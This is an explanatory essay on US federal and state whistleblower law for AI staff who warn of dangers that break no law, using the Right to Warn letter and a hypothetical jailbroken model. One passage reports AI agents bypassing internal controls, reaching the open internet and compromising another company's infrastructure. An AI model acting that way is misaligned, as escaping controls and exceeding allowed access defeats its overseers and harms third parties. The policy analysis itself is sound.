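# Whistleblower protection for AI staff who report dangers that break no law

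## What whistleblower law protects and what AI staff want to report

A whistleblower is someone, usually an employee, who reports wrongdoing or danger inside an organisation to a person who can do something about it. Whistleblower protection laws forbid employers to punish employees for such reports. The Congressional Research Service's *Compilation of Federal Whistleblower Protection Statutes* describes whistleblowers generally as employees who report "misconduct or illegal activity" by their employers, and illegality is still the usual test for protection. Since 2024, staff at the companies that build the most capable AI systems have objected that this test leaves them out. Many of the dangers they fear break no law, so an employer may be free to fire the person who reports them.

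### An exception to the freedom to fire

In the United States, an employer can generally fire a worker who has no written contract "for good cause, bad cause, or no cause at all", as Muhl wrote in *The employment-at-will doctrine* (2001). Someone fired for warning the government about an employer therefore has no legal claim by default. A whistleblower law makes an exception by forbidding the employer to fire a worker because of the report. The employer may still fire that worker for poor work or for no reason.

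*How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from LawAI, a research institute on AI and law, defends this exception on the grounds that if companies could punish people for reporting crimes, others would keep quiet. It argues that the public's interest in enforcing its laws justifies some interference with freedom of contract. Workers usually seek a remedy after the retaliation, by suing or complaining to a government agency, and may win money or their old job back. Retaliation can include demotion, threats and loss of pay as well as firing, though statutes differ on the details.

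A protected disclosure is a report for which the law forbids the employer to punish the person who made it. Four questions decide whether a report qualifies:

- Subject: is this the kind of matter the law covers, such as a crime or a danger to public health?
- Person: does the law cover someone in the reporter's position?
- Recipient: did the report go to someone whom the law allows to receive it?
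- Belief: did the reporter have good enough grounds for thinking it true?

If the answer to any one of these questions is no, the claim normally fails, even if the report satisfies the others. For example, an accurate report of a crime may be unprotected because it went to a newspaper, or because the person who made it was a contractor rather than an employee.

Whistleblower protections vary a great deal from law to law. *Gaps and Disparities in Whistleblower Law*, a guide from the US House of Representatives' Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds, describes some federal statutes that protect job applicants, interns and volunteers, and others that limit the rights of employees on probation. Some statutes protect only reports to particular recipients, such as Congress or an inspector general (an agency's internal watchdog), while others also protect public statements. Technology workers have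 no statute of their own, so they have to rely on laws about other subjects, such as workplace safety or securities fraud, which may not cover what they report.

Belief is often the easiest of the four to satisfy, because the reporter need not turn out to be right. Under the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989, which covers most US federal civil servants, a belief is reasonable if a disinterested observer could reach the same conclusion from the essential facts that the employee knew or could easily find out (Congressional Research Service, *The Whistleblower Protection Act (WPA)*, 2024). The employee doesn't need definitive proof, and the violation need not have happened yet, so long as it is "real and immediate". Otherwise employees would have to choose between speaking early without protection and waiting until the damage was done.

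The same statute does not protect mere disagreement with a policy. That limit could matter a good deal for AI staff, because an employer can describe almost any warning as a difference of opinion about how much risk is acceptable.

### The Right to Warn letter

The argument over AI whistleblowers became public in the weeks after news broke that OpenAI had been pressing departing staff to give up their right to criticise it or lose their equity. On 4 June, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024) published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter to the industry. By TIME's count, eleven of the thirteen signatories were current or former employees of OpenAI and the other two of Google DeepMind. Six signatories stayed anonymous, including four who still worked at OpenAI. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

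The signatories argued that AI companies hold information about what their systems can do, how well their safeguards work and how large the various risks are, but had only weak duties to share any of this with governments and none to share it with the wider public. Staff were therefore among the few people who could hold the companies to account, yet confidentiality agreements allowed them to raise concerns only with the companies that might be failing to act. The signatories wrote that ordinary whistleblower protections did not help enough because these "focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks in question were "not yet regulated".

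The signatories asked the companies for four commitments. First, a company should not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risk, or use an employee's vested financial benefits to punish such criticism. Second, it should set up a verifiably anonymous way for staff to raise concerns with its board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. Third, it should support a culture of open criticism and let staff speak to those bodies and the public, so long as they protect trade secrets. Fourth, it should not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. The signatories accepted that once an adequate anonymous process existed, staff should use it before going public.

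All four requests went to companies and none asked for a statute, which limits what they could achieve even where a company agreed. In October 2024 OpenAI published a policy that lets staff raise concerns and prohibits retaliation, but *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study from the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), warns that its protections may be voluntary and not legally binding. Legislators took up the subject later, in California's SB 53 and in the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which is still before Congress.

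The signatories' account of the law holds up well as a generalisation. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of the state's governor, drew on a survey of protections in several jurisdictions and reported that many focus on violations of the law. It gives the example of a company that releases a model without following its own safety policy, which may clearly create a risk and still break no law. However, LawAI points to statutes that protect workers who report dangerous conditions whether or not anyone has broken a rule. These mostly cover particular industries or public employees, or apply in particular states.

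Most of the evidence that insiders' warnings are useful comes from industries other than AI. AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) credits whistleblower protections with exposing 40% of fraud in other industries, compared with 16.5% for internal audits. But fraud is illegal by definition, so this is good evidence that employees notice wrongdoing and much weaker evidence that they judge lawful risks correctly.

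On 1 October 2026, two years after the letter, OpenAI said it had fired three researchers. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026), all three had posted regularly about AI safety in the weeks before, and one had put the chance that AI kills all humans at more than 10%. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures, in work involving an external organisation that evaluates AI models. The researchers say OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety, as Huo reported in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

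The two sides disagree about motive, but motive matters in a whistleblower claim only if there was a protected disclosure. A public estimate of the odds of extinction does not identify a broken law, though the researchers may have raised other matters in private.

### How a grave danger can be lawful

A "lawful danger" here means a serious risk to the public created by conduct that breaks no existing law or rule. Risks on the scale that AI staff describe can be lawful partly because law tends to lag behind technology. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) gives the example of Napster, a file-sharing service that started in 1999. At first it was unclear whether Napster's practices were illegal. By the time the courts had settled the point, new services with slightly different technology had appeared, and lower courts found those lawful until the Supreme Court reversed them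 in 2005. An employee who raised the alarm about one of these services in 2004 would have been reporting conduct that lower courts had just found lawful.

AI risks are also matters of probability, and the harm often comes through someone else's actions. Suppose, as LawAI does, that a company releases a model even though internal tests show that, after a little jailbreaking (prompting that gets around the model's refusals), it gives extremely effective help to a person trying to make a biological weapon. On the day of release nobody has been hurt, and perhaps nobody ever will be. If an attack does happen, the obvious criminal is the attacker. A warning is most useful before an attack, when it is also hardest to point to a violation.

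Rules on what a developer must do before release would help, since breaking one would itself be a violation, but the United States has few. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, found no broad American requirement to disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish how they assess certain catastrophic risks, but much of the rest depends on promises. In September 2026, executives of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a safety pledge at the White House that President Trump called "morally binding". An employee who reports that a company has ignored the pledge would still have to find a law that the company also broke.

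An incident from July 2026 shows that timing can determine whether a danger involves a breach of the law. OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) had bypassed internal controls, reached the open internet and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Several bodies of law may apply after such an incident. Merken and Scarcella mention state laws on data breaches, and the possibility that prosecutors would argue that a developer had recklessly or knowingly allowed a crime. But a company that only discovers alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to tell the public. An engineer who had noticed in June that the controls were weak would have had a serious danger to report, but quite possibly no legal violation.

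A really dangerous release may never be completely lawful. Bullock and Arnold concede that America has some very broad criminal statutes, and that an enterprising prosecutor might win a conviction after a disaster. But an employee has to decide whether to speak before any disaster happens, without knowing how a court would rule, so a doubtful violation may discourage them from reporting nearly as much as no violation would.

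Legislators have had reasons to tie protection to illegality. A court can check whether someone reasonably suspected a breach of a particular rule much more easily than it can check whether a risk was too high. LawAI also notes that if a law protected every disclosure about advanced models, companies could obtain a rival's secrets simply by hiring its staff, and publishing the details of a dangerous capability might help others reproduce it. These are good reasons to limit a wider law carefully, but they seem weaker as reasons to leave out lawful dangers altogether, since an employee can describe such a danger to a government agency in confidence.

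### A test case

The following example, adapted from Bullock and Arnold, makes it possible to compare one law with another.

A company trains a model that beats its competitors on a wide range of tests. A routine internal safety evaluation finds that, with some jailbreaking, users can get the model to plan and carry out cyberattacks. The evaluators believe these attacks could do tens of millions of dollars in damage and cripple critical infrastructure. The company is under intense pressure to keep up with its rivals, and it releases the model with safeguards that its staff think an attacker could easily get around. An employee who knows the evaluation results reports them in confidence to an appropriate government agency. The company finds out and fires the employee.

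In version A the company has said nothing false. It may have said nothing at all about cyberattacks.

In version B, it has also publicly misstated its safety test results, for example by announcing that they showed no serious risk.

Bullock and Arnold's hypothetical includes the misstatement, yet they considered the illegality of the company's behaviour "at the very least highly uncertain". Version A removes the misstatement, which is the fact that most resembles ordinary wrongdoing. The difficulty lies mainly in the subject of the report, since most of the other facts favour the employee. The person is a member of staff rather than an outside contractor, reported to a public authority rather than the press, and based the belief on the company's own evaluation.

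Version B gives the employee a stronger case that the company broke the law. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, can pursue companies for deceptive practices, and Merken and Scarcella note that this could include a developer that conceals known dangers or makes inaccurate claims about its safeguards. But the model is equally dangerous in both versions. Where protection depends on a violation, then, staff may have less to report at a company that keeps quiet about its test results than at one that lies about them.

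## Checking a warning against United States federal law

No federal statute protects private-sector whistleblowers in general, as LawAI notes, so an AI employee has to find a narrower one that fits. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) lists aviation, food safety, environmental protection, nuclear power and mining among the industries with their own whistleblower laws.

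An employee who reports a clear violation of federal law may still be unprotected, because whistleblower statutes cover only certain kinds of violations. In version B of the test case, the Federal Trade Commission might pursue the company for deceiving its customers. But the Federal Trade Commission Act does not protect employees who report deception, so an employee who reported the company to the Commission would need protection from another law.

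The nearest thing to a general rule is a criminal statute, 18 U.S.C. 1513(e), which prohibits damaging someone's livelihood because they gave a law enforcement officer truthful information about a federal offence. Wilson and colleagues report that OpenAI employees invoked it in a July 2024 complaint. However, only prosecutors can enforce the statute, not the worker who lost the job. It doesn't cover version A, where there is probably no offence to report, and it would cover version B only if the misstatement amounted to a crime such as wire fraud (fraud by electronic communication).

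### Federal employees

The Whistleblower Protection Act would cover the test case if the employee worked for the government. It protects reports of "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety" as well as reports of illegality, and the employee does not have to identify a rule that the danger breaks.

In 2003, shortly after a warning about hijackings, a federal air marshal named Robert MacLean learned that the government was cancelling overnight missions to save money. He thought this was dangerous and told a reporter. The government later fired him for disclosing sensitive security information, which its regulations prohibited. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a ban found only in regulations did not remove his protection under the Whistleblower Protection Act.

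The Act does not protect the engineer in either version of the test case, A or B, because the engineer works for a private company. According to the Department of Defense (DoD) Office of Inspector General (2022), the Act covers members of the competitive service (ordinary civil service posts), career senior executives and some other federal staff. A government scientist who tested the same model and reached the same conclusion could report it with protection.

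### Companies with federal contracts

Two other statutes extend the language about danger to parts of the private sector. One, 41 U.S.C. 4712, covers employees of organisations that hold federal contracts or grants, including subcontractors. The other, 10 U.S.C. 4701, does much the same for Defense Department and NASA contractors. They offer the best federal argument in version A, since several leading AI companies work for the government. In July 2025, the Defense Department announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

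The civilian statute, in the U.S. Code's *Title 41—Public Contracts*, lists five subjects that an employee may report. Three of them, mismanagement, abuse of authority and violations of law, must each concern a federal contract or grant. The fourth is gross waste of federal funds. The fifth is "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", with no mention of a contract.

Suppose the company in the test case has a federal contract to supply translation software, and the dangerous model has nothing to do with that contract. Does the statute protect the employee who reports the model?

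The wording suggests that a warning about danger need not concern a federal contract or grant. Congress tied three of the other subjects to a contract or grant but did not tie danger to one, and courts usually treat such a difference as deliberate. The separation is clearer in the defence version, in the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, which puts contract mismanagement, waste and violations in one paragraph for the Defense Department and another for NASA, and puts danger in a third. The federal procurement rules also list danger separately, with no link to a contract, both in *3.903 Policy*, which applies across government, and in its defence counterpart, *203.903 Policy*. The guide *Whistleblower Information for Employees of Federal Contractors and Grantees* also counts danger as a separate form of wrongdoing.

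Other official guidance is narrower. The Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds' *Healthcare Whistleblowing Fact Sheet* describes the law as protecting people who expose wrongdoing, including dangers to the public, "connected to the underlying grant or contract". The Small Business Administration's *Whistleblower Protection Laws* page refers to disclosures "about a Federal grant or contract". The DoD Office of Inspector General likewise describes the defence statute as covering wrongdoing related to a Defense Department contract or grant. These short summaries do not bind a court, but they show how the officials who first receive a complaint might read it.

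The structure of the law also gives the narrow reading some support. An employee who suffers retaliation complains first to the inspector general of "the executive agency involved", which makes most sense if the report related to that agency's contract. A company could add that Congress wanted to protect public money and programmes. On the broad reading, even a small contract for office software would bring a company's entire business under the statute wherever public safety was at stake.

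The case law does not settle the matter. In *Ficarra v. SourceAmerica* (2020), an employee reported that his employer was understating its profits on commercial contracts that did not involve the government. The court dismissed his claims under both statutes, but he had reported a financial irregularity, not a danger to the public.

In *Kappouta v. Valiant Integrated Services* (2023), a defence contractor's employee had reported that a drunken co-worker shoved her in a bar at the US embassy compound in Baghdad. The Ninth Circuit held that a violation of law relates to a defence contract if it relates to the contract's purpose or affects the services the contractor provides, and that the shove did neither. A company might ask a court to apply the same test to dangers. An employee who reported a danger could answer that the test interprets the words "related to", which do not appear in the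 statute's paragraph on danger.

Courts have rarely addressed such questions. Congress enacted the civilian statute in 2013, but in March 2026 the Fifth Circuit still quoted a description of it as having "scant interpretive case law" in *Beltran v. Lockheed Martin Corporation* (2026). Nestor Beltran, a quality inspector, had complained that supervisors undermined inspectors' efforts to ensure that aircraft met specifications. The judges assumed, without deciding, that the statute protected his email, but ruled against him because the company had shown that it would have fired him anyway for insubordination.

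The broad reading seems better, because the narrow reading requires a court to add words that Congress left out. But an employee who relied on the broad reading would be taking a considerable risk.

That risk is smaller if the government is buying the dangerous model itself. The agency would then receive a model whose safeguards an attacker could easily get around, so the report would concern the contract on almost any reading. Version B would be stronger still if the company had given the agency the same false test results. That could be a violation of law related to the contract, and the False Claims Act separately protects employees who try to stop fraud against the government.

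The employee would also have to choose the recipient carefully. Both statutes protect reports to:

- members of Congress and representatives of its committees
- inspectors general and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress
- federal employees who oversee the relevant contracts
- authorised officials of the Justice Department or another law enforcement agency
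- courts and grand juries
- people inside the company whose job includes investigating or dealing with misconduct.

Expertise alone does not put an agency on this list. The employee in the test case might reasonably think first of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect critical infrastructure from attack. But its technical staff are not law enforcement officers and may have no role in the company's contracts. Reporting to the FBI, or to the inspector general of the agency's parent department, would be much safer.

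Protection also depends on which company employs the worker. In *Angeline v. ATCS, PLLC*, a trainer who worked for a subcontractor on a disaster recovery project sued the main contractor. The court decided that the civilian statute covers retaliation by a worker's own employer or, at most, by a business with similar power over the worker. An AI company that does its government work through a separate subsidiary might argue that the rest of its staff do not work for a contractor. A company with an "other transaction" agreement, a flexible arrangement outside the ordinary procurement rules, might also argue that it has no contract, because the statute does not mention such agreements. The Defense Department used one for its award to OpenAI.

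The statutes also exclude an intelligence contractor's employee if the disclosure relates to an intelligence agency's activity, or if the employee discovered the information while providing services to that agency. This exclusion would probably not apply in the test case, because a routine internal evaluation revealed the danger. It might apply if the company had run the same evaluation for the National Security Agency.

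Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers what would happen if the government took over developing AGI (AI that matches or exceeds people in all cognitive areas). She suggests broadening the contractor law's requirement of a substantial and specific danger to cover disclosures that staff reasonably believe would make a catastrophe less likely. That would help staff whose evidence is about probabilities. However, if an intelligence agency ran the project, Congress would also have to change the exclusion.

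In the test case, the contractor statutes do not protect the employee if the company has no federal contract or grant. If the government is buying the model and the report goes to a listed recipient, they probably protect the employee in both versions. If the contract is for something else, protection in both versions depends on a question of interpretation that appears to be unsettled.

### The securities route

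AI staff have also tried to fit safety concerns into the law on investor fraud. The two relevant statutes are the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other large companies, and the Dodd-Frank Act, which it passed in 2010 after the financial crisis. Neither protects reports of danger as such, so to use them an employee has to present a warning about a model as a report that the company misled its investors.

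The argument goes like this:

1. The company makes a statement about safety, such as a promise to test its models in a certain way or an announcement that tests found no serious risk.
2. The employee knows facts that make the statement false or misleading.
3. The statement is material, which means that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important.
4. The deception is connected with people buying or selling the company's shares or other securities.
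5. The employee reports the deception, and not only the danger, to someone whom the statute recognises.

According to Wilson and colleagues, the OpenAI complaint alleged that the company had failed to meet its public commitments on AI safety, and so had knowingly misrepresented or left out facts that mattered to investors. The complaint also alleged that the company's agreements with staff unlawfully discouraged reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of investment markets. The case was still unresolved in June 2025.

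In version B the first two steps are simple, because the company has announced that its tests showed no serious risk and the employee has seen the results. The third is harder, because the evaluators expect attacks costing tens of millions of dollars, mostly to others, and a company worth hundreds of billions could say that this would hardly matter to its investors. The employee could reply that crippled infrastructure would bring lawsuits, lost customers and new regulation. That is plausible, but protection would then depend on how much a disaster would cost shareholders, which may have little to do with how many people it would hurt.

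Under Sarbanes-Oxley, a reasonable belief is again enough if it concerns a listed violation, such as securities fraud, a breach of SEC rules, or mail, wire or bank fraud. Wire fraud might be the easier argument in version B, since the company may have lied to its customers to sell them the model. The Labor Department's Administrative Review Board held in *Sylvester v. Parexel* (2011) that a report of wire fraud need not involve fraud against shareholders, though some courts have taken a narrower view.

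The case could also depend on what the employee told the agency. A report that described the cyberattacks but didn't mention the company's announcement might count as a report of danger alone, even though the employee knew about the false statement. An employee in version B would do well to mention the false statement in the first paragraph of the report.

#### Which companies the two statutes cover

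Sarbanes-Oxley mainly covers companies that have registered securities with the SEC or must file regular reports with it, along with subsidiaries in their consolidated accounts. It covers Alphabet (which owns Google DeepMind), Meta and Microsoft. Wilson and colleagues point out that many AI companies are privately held, and most of those fall outside the Act until they list their shares or otherwise have to file reports.

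Private businesses that work for public companies are a partial exception. In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), which *Angeline v. ATCS, PLLC* discusses, the Supreme Court held that Sarbanes-Oxley protects the employees of a public company's private contractor from retaliation by the contractor. But the private firms in *Lawson* managed mutual funds that had no employees of their own. Extending the holding to an AI start-up that merely sells its model to a listed bank would go well beyond those facts.

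Dodd-Frank has no such limit on employers. Its ban on retaliation also applies to private companies, which can commit securities fraud when they sell shares to investors. Its protection depends on who receives the report, as the Supreme Court made clear in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018).

Paul Somers, a vice president at a company that owned data centres, told senior managers that he suspected violations of securities law, and the company fired him. He had missed the deadline for a complaint under Sarbanes-Oxley, so he sued under Dodd-Frank. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously against him because Dodd-Frank defines a whistleblower as someone who provides information about a securities violation to the SEC, and he had not done so before he was fired. Under rules the SEC adopted in 2020, the information must be in writing and must reach the SEC before the retaliation.

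The two laws therefore leave a gap at private AI companies. An employee who discovers that investors are being misled and tells a manager first, as most people would, is not protected by Sarbanes-Oxley, because the company is private, or by Dodd-Frank until a report reaches the SEC. Until then, neither law stops the company from firing that person. This is a problem for the Right to Warn signatories' idea that staff should try confidential channels first.

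Internal reports are safer at a listed company than at a private one. Sarbanes-Oxley protects reports to a supervisor or someone with authority to investigate misconduct, as well as reports to federal regulators, law enforcement agencies and members of Congress. The employee in version B would have a reasonable claim against a listed company after reporting the false announcement to any of them. Against a private company, the claim would probably fail unless the employee had reported to the SEC.

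#### Why the argument fails in version A

Version A involves no false statement to report. Investors might want to know that the model can attack critical infrastructure, but silence is not usually securities fraud. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a "pure omission" does not violate the main rule against misleading statements to investors, but a half-truth can, because the missing fact makes what the company did say misleading.

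This leaves an employee some room to argue. A company that praises its testing programme but leaves out its worst result may have told a half-truth. Listed companies must also describe the main risks to their business in their annual reports, and Sarbanes-Oxley covers breaches of SEC rules. An employee of a listed company in version A might argue that the evaluation belonged in that description. But the employee would need to reasonably believe that the omission broke the rule, and would again face the objection that tens of millions of dollars is a small sum for a very large company.

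Wilson and colleagues see the same weakness wherever a company has made no public safety commitments. SB 53 may reduce the problem in California, because a safety policy that a company has to publish can turn out to be false. The law does not help when a company accurately describes a weak policy and follows it.

### Complaints about workplace safety

Section 11(c) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act is in one way the most promising of these statutes, because it covers most private employers, including AI companies. It forbids retaliation against employees who complain about health and safety, even if they cannot show that the employer broke a safety standard. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the Labor Department, investigates claims of retaliation.

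In one example, described in OSHA's *Federal court denies health provider's bid* (2022), the Labor Department sued a health provider on Staten Island, alleging that it suspended and then fired an employee who reported concerns about exposure to COVID-19 at work. The federal judge allowed the Department to continue seeking damages even though a court had already dismissed the employee's own claim under state law. Employees generally cannot sue under section 11(c) themselves, so they have to rely on the government to bring a case.

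The difficulty for AI staff is what their warnings are about. The Labor Department's regulations require a complaint to relate to conditions at the workplace, and exclude complaints "touching only upon general public safety and health". Unlike a virus spreading in a clinic, which endangers the people who work there, a model that helps strangers attack a power grid endangers the general public and poses no special danger to the people who built it.

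The test case therefore fails in both versions, and the false announcement in version B makes no difference. Section 11(c) might cover a few unusual AI cases, such as a laboratory that exposed its own staff to hazardous biological material while testing a model, but those would be ordinary workplace hazards.

### Industries where a hazard is enough

Congress has sometimes protected private-sector workers who report a hazard that breaks no rule. The earliest example here comes from coal mining. In November 1968 an explosion at a mine in Farmington, West Virginia, killed 78 people. Congress responded with the Federal Coal Mine Health and Safety Act of 1969, which forbade mining companies to punish miners for telling the government about "any alleged violation or danger". The successor statute of 1977 also protects miners who complain to the mine's operator about a danger.

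Protection for railroad workers developed more gradually. In 1980 Congress amended the Federal Railroad Safety Act of 1970 to protect workers who reported violations or refused to work in hazardous conditions. They could refuse only if a reasonable person would see an imminent danger of death or serious injury, with no time to remove it in the ordinary way. In 2007, in a law that carried out the 9/11 Commission's recommendations, Congress strengthened the protections and added a clause for reporting "a hazardous safety or security condition". In 2008 it added the words "in good faith".

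That clause does not require a violation or an imminent danger. In *Ziparo v. CSX Transportation* (2021), a train conductor complained that managers were pressing him to falsify records and that the stress was distracting him and his crew from working safely. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that an honest belief in the hazard was enough and that the hazard did not have to be a physical object such as a damaged track.

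Similarly, under the Surface Transportation Assistance Act of 1982, a truck driver may refuse to operate a vehicle if its unsafe condition gives reasonable grounds to fear serious injury to the driver or the public. LawAI adds that statutes of this kind often direct an agency to set up a process for workers to report security problems and vulnerabilities.

All three laws first protected people who worked close to the hazard. A miner who smells gas should not have to find the relevant regulation before speaking, and a conductor can see that a brake is faulty without knowing whether an inspector would call it a violation. Protecting the miner or the conductor also protects everyone else in the mine or on the train. AI staff are in a different position, since the evaluator in the test case is in no more danger than anyone else.

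That weakens the analogy, but the analogy still has some force. By 1982 Congress was protecting truck drivers who feared for the public as well as for themselves, and by 2007 it was protecting railroad workers who reported security weaknesses that a terrorist might exploit. Such a weakness is much like the one in the test case, where the harm would come through an outside attacker and may never happen. If a clause like the one for railroads covered AI companies, the employee would have a strong claim in version A.

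The Food Safety Modernization Act and the aviation statute, AIR21, would be worse models because they tie protection to violations. AIR21, for example, protects reports about breaches of federal air safety rules and standards. This may not matter much in aviation, where the rules are so detailed that a serious danger will usually break one of them. The same wording in an AI statute would achieve far less, because there are so few rules for an AI company to break.

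Even when a law is well worded, a worker may wait a long time to benefit from it. Wilson and colleagues describe the case of John Barnett, a whistleblower at the aircraft maker Boeing. OSHA took nearly four years to investigate his complaint, another three years passed before lawyers took his sworn testimony, and he died before the case ended.

### Results for the test case

The table assumes that the employee reasonably believed the evaluation and that the company fired the employee because of the report.

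| Federal law | Who is covered | What the report must concern | Version A: nothing false said | Version B: test results misstated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower Protection Act | Most federal civil servants | Illegality, waste or a substantial and specific danger | No: private employee | No: private employee |
| Contractor statutes, where the government is buying the model | Employees of federal contractors and grant recipients | Contract wrongdoing or a substantial and specific danger | Probably, if the recipient is on the list | Probably, and more strongly if the company also misled the agency |
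| Contractor statutes, where the contract is for something else | The same | The same | Unsettled | Unsettled |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Mainly employees of listed companies and their subsidiaries | Listed kinds of fraud or a breach of SEC rules | Probably not | Probably, at a listed company, if the report describes the deception |
| Dodd-Frank Act | Employees of public and private companies who report to the SEC | A violation of securities law | Probably not | Possibly, if a written report reached the SEC before the firing |
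| Occupational Safety and Health Act, section 11(c) | Most private employees | Health and safety at the workplace | No: the danger is to the public | No: the danger is to the public |
| Federal Railroad Safety Act | Railroad employees | A violation or a hazardous condition | No: wrong industry | No: wrong industry |

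## Checking a warning against state law

Several states protect whistleblowers in almost every industry, which Congress has not done for private-sector employees. AI staff whose warnings fit none of the federal statutes may therefore still have a claim under state law. Some states protect only reports of illegal conduct, while others also protect reports of danger.

### California's general statute

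Most of the people who build the most advanced models work in California, and LawAI calls section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code the most important whistleblower law for staff at frontier AI companies. The section (full text on FindLaw) bars employers from retaliating against an employee for reporting information that the employee has "reasonable cause to believe" reveals a breach of a state or federal statute or of a local, state or federal rule.

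The violation can be of almost any kind. In version B of the test case, the company has probably deceived its customers, which the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits. Section 1102.5 protects the employee who reports the deception, although that Act does not.

The employee also has a wide choice of recipients. The section covers disclosures to any "government or law enforcement agency", so the employee could safely report to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, although the federal contractor statutes might not protect that report. It also covers disclosures to a manager, or to a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the violation. An employee of a private AI company in California can therefore raise a suspected fraud with a manager first, whereas federal securities law doesn't protect the employee until a report reaches the SEC.

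Some of the smaller provisions suit AI staff well. The section applies even if reporting problems is part of the employee's job, so a company could not argue that a safety evaluator was only doing their job. It also covers employees whose employer believes they have made a report or may make one, so a company that fired someone it wrongly suspected of reporting would still be liable. And it forbids retaliation against an employee because a family member blew the whistle. This helps AI staff because, as LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out, both spouses often work in the AI industry in the Bay Area.

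In version A, however, section 1102.5 alone probably would not protect the employee. They could describe the evaluation, the weak safeguards and the attacks that the evaluators expect, and still be unable to name a law that the company broke. They might point to one of America's broad criminal statutes, but a court might not find it reasonable to believe that the company broke it.

LawAI notes that the section also leaves out contractors, whom AI companies often use for safety testing. The section does not apply when an employer acts against an employee for violating the confidentiality of trade secrets, and a company might well claim that its internal test results are trade secrets.

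### New York and Illinois

Commentators disagree about which states protect reports of lawful dangers. Some of the confusion probably comes from outdated information, because New York and Illinois used to require a violation of law and no longer do.

In *Quirk v. Emergency Housing Group* (2003), the New York Appellate Division upheld the dismissal of a whistleblower's claim. It explained that section 740 of New York's Labor Law required "an actual violation of law, rule, or regulation" that also created a substantial and specific danger to the public. An employee who reported a lawful danger therefore had no claim, nor did one who reasonably but wrongly believed the law had been broken.

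New York Labor Law Section 740 now protects an employee who discloses an activity, policy or practice that the employee reasonably believes either breaks the law or "poses a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety" (New York State Senate, *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*). This wording took effect on 26 January 2022, according to the New York State Department of Labor's *Notice of Employee Rights, Protections, and Obligations Under Labor Law Section 740*.

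In version A the employee would have a good argument that the release meets this test. The danger is specific, since the evaluators have identified the model, the method and the kind of attack. The employee could argue that it threatens health or safety because the evaluators expect attacks that cripple critical infrastructure, and people can die when hospitals lose power. The company might say that the other expected harm, tens of millions of dollars in damage, is only an economic loss.

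The harder condition in New York concerns the order of events. An employee who goes to a public body must first make a good-faith effort to notify a supervisor and give the employer a reasonable opportunity to correct the problem. The employee may skip this step in five situations:

- there is an imminent and serious danger to public health or safety
- the employee reasonably believes that telling the supervisor would lead to the destruction of evidence or other concealment
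- the practice could reasonably be expected to endanger a child's welfare
- the employee reasonably believes that telling the supervisor would lead to physical harm to someone
- the employee reasonably believes that the supervisor already knows and will not correct the problem.

The last exception fits the test case best, because the company ran the evaluation itself and released the model anyway. But the employee would need some reason to think the supervisor had seen the results. The statute defines a supervisor as someone who directs the employee's work, or a manager who can take corrective action over "the violation" the employee complains about. The second half of that definition is hard to apply when there is no violation, so an employee in version A would be wise to tell their line manager in writing before going to an agency, even if senior executives plainly know about the danger.

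Section 740 is broad in other respects, covering former employees and individual independent contractors who have no employees. It also protects an employee who objects to a dangerous practice or refuses to take part in it, so an engineer who refused to work on the release could have a claim without reporting anything to an agency.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 103-0867* rewrote the state's Whistleblower Act from 1 January 2025. The Act had previously covered only disclosures that an employee had reasonable cause to believe revealed a violation of a state or federal law, rule or regulation. Section 15, *Retaliation for certain disclosures prohibited*, now also protects an employee with a "good faith belief" that an activity, policy or practice "poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety".

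This gives the employee in version A the simplest claim under any of the general state statutes considered here. The employee may report to any government or law enforcement agency and doesn't have to tell the company first. The standard of belief may also be easier to meet, because the legislature replaced "reasonable cause to believe" with "good faith belief", which suggests it meant to require only honesty. The Second Circuit read similar words in the federal railroad statute that way, though an Illinois court need not follow it.

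The Illinois Act protects employees who refuse to take part in something only if they believe that taking part would break the law, so the engineer who declined to work on a lawful but dangerous release would be less protected in Illinois than in New York.

The Act's protection may also be less certain before a release than after one, because the Act refers to an activity that "poses" a danger. A company could argue that a plan to release a model poses no danger yet. The Illinois General Assembly's *HB2925* (2025), a bill introduced that February, would have settled the point by covering any "past, current, or future activity". Section 15 did not contain those words at the end of 2025. The employee could answer that the plan is itself a policy or practice, and that a warning does the most good while the company can still change the plan.

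### New Jersey's distinction between reporting and objecting

New Jersey's Conscientious Employee Protection Act mentions public safety, but not in its clause on disclosures to a supervisor or public body. In the text on FindLaw, that clause covers violations of law and conduct that is "fraudulent or criminal". It also covers reports of poor patient care, but only from licensed or certified health care professionals.

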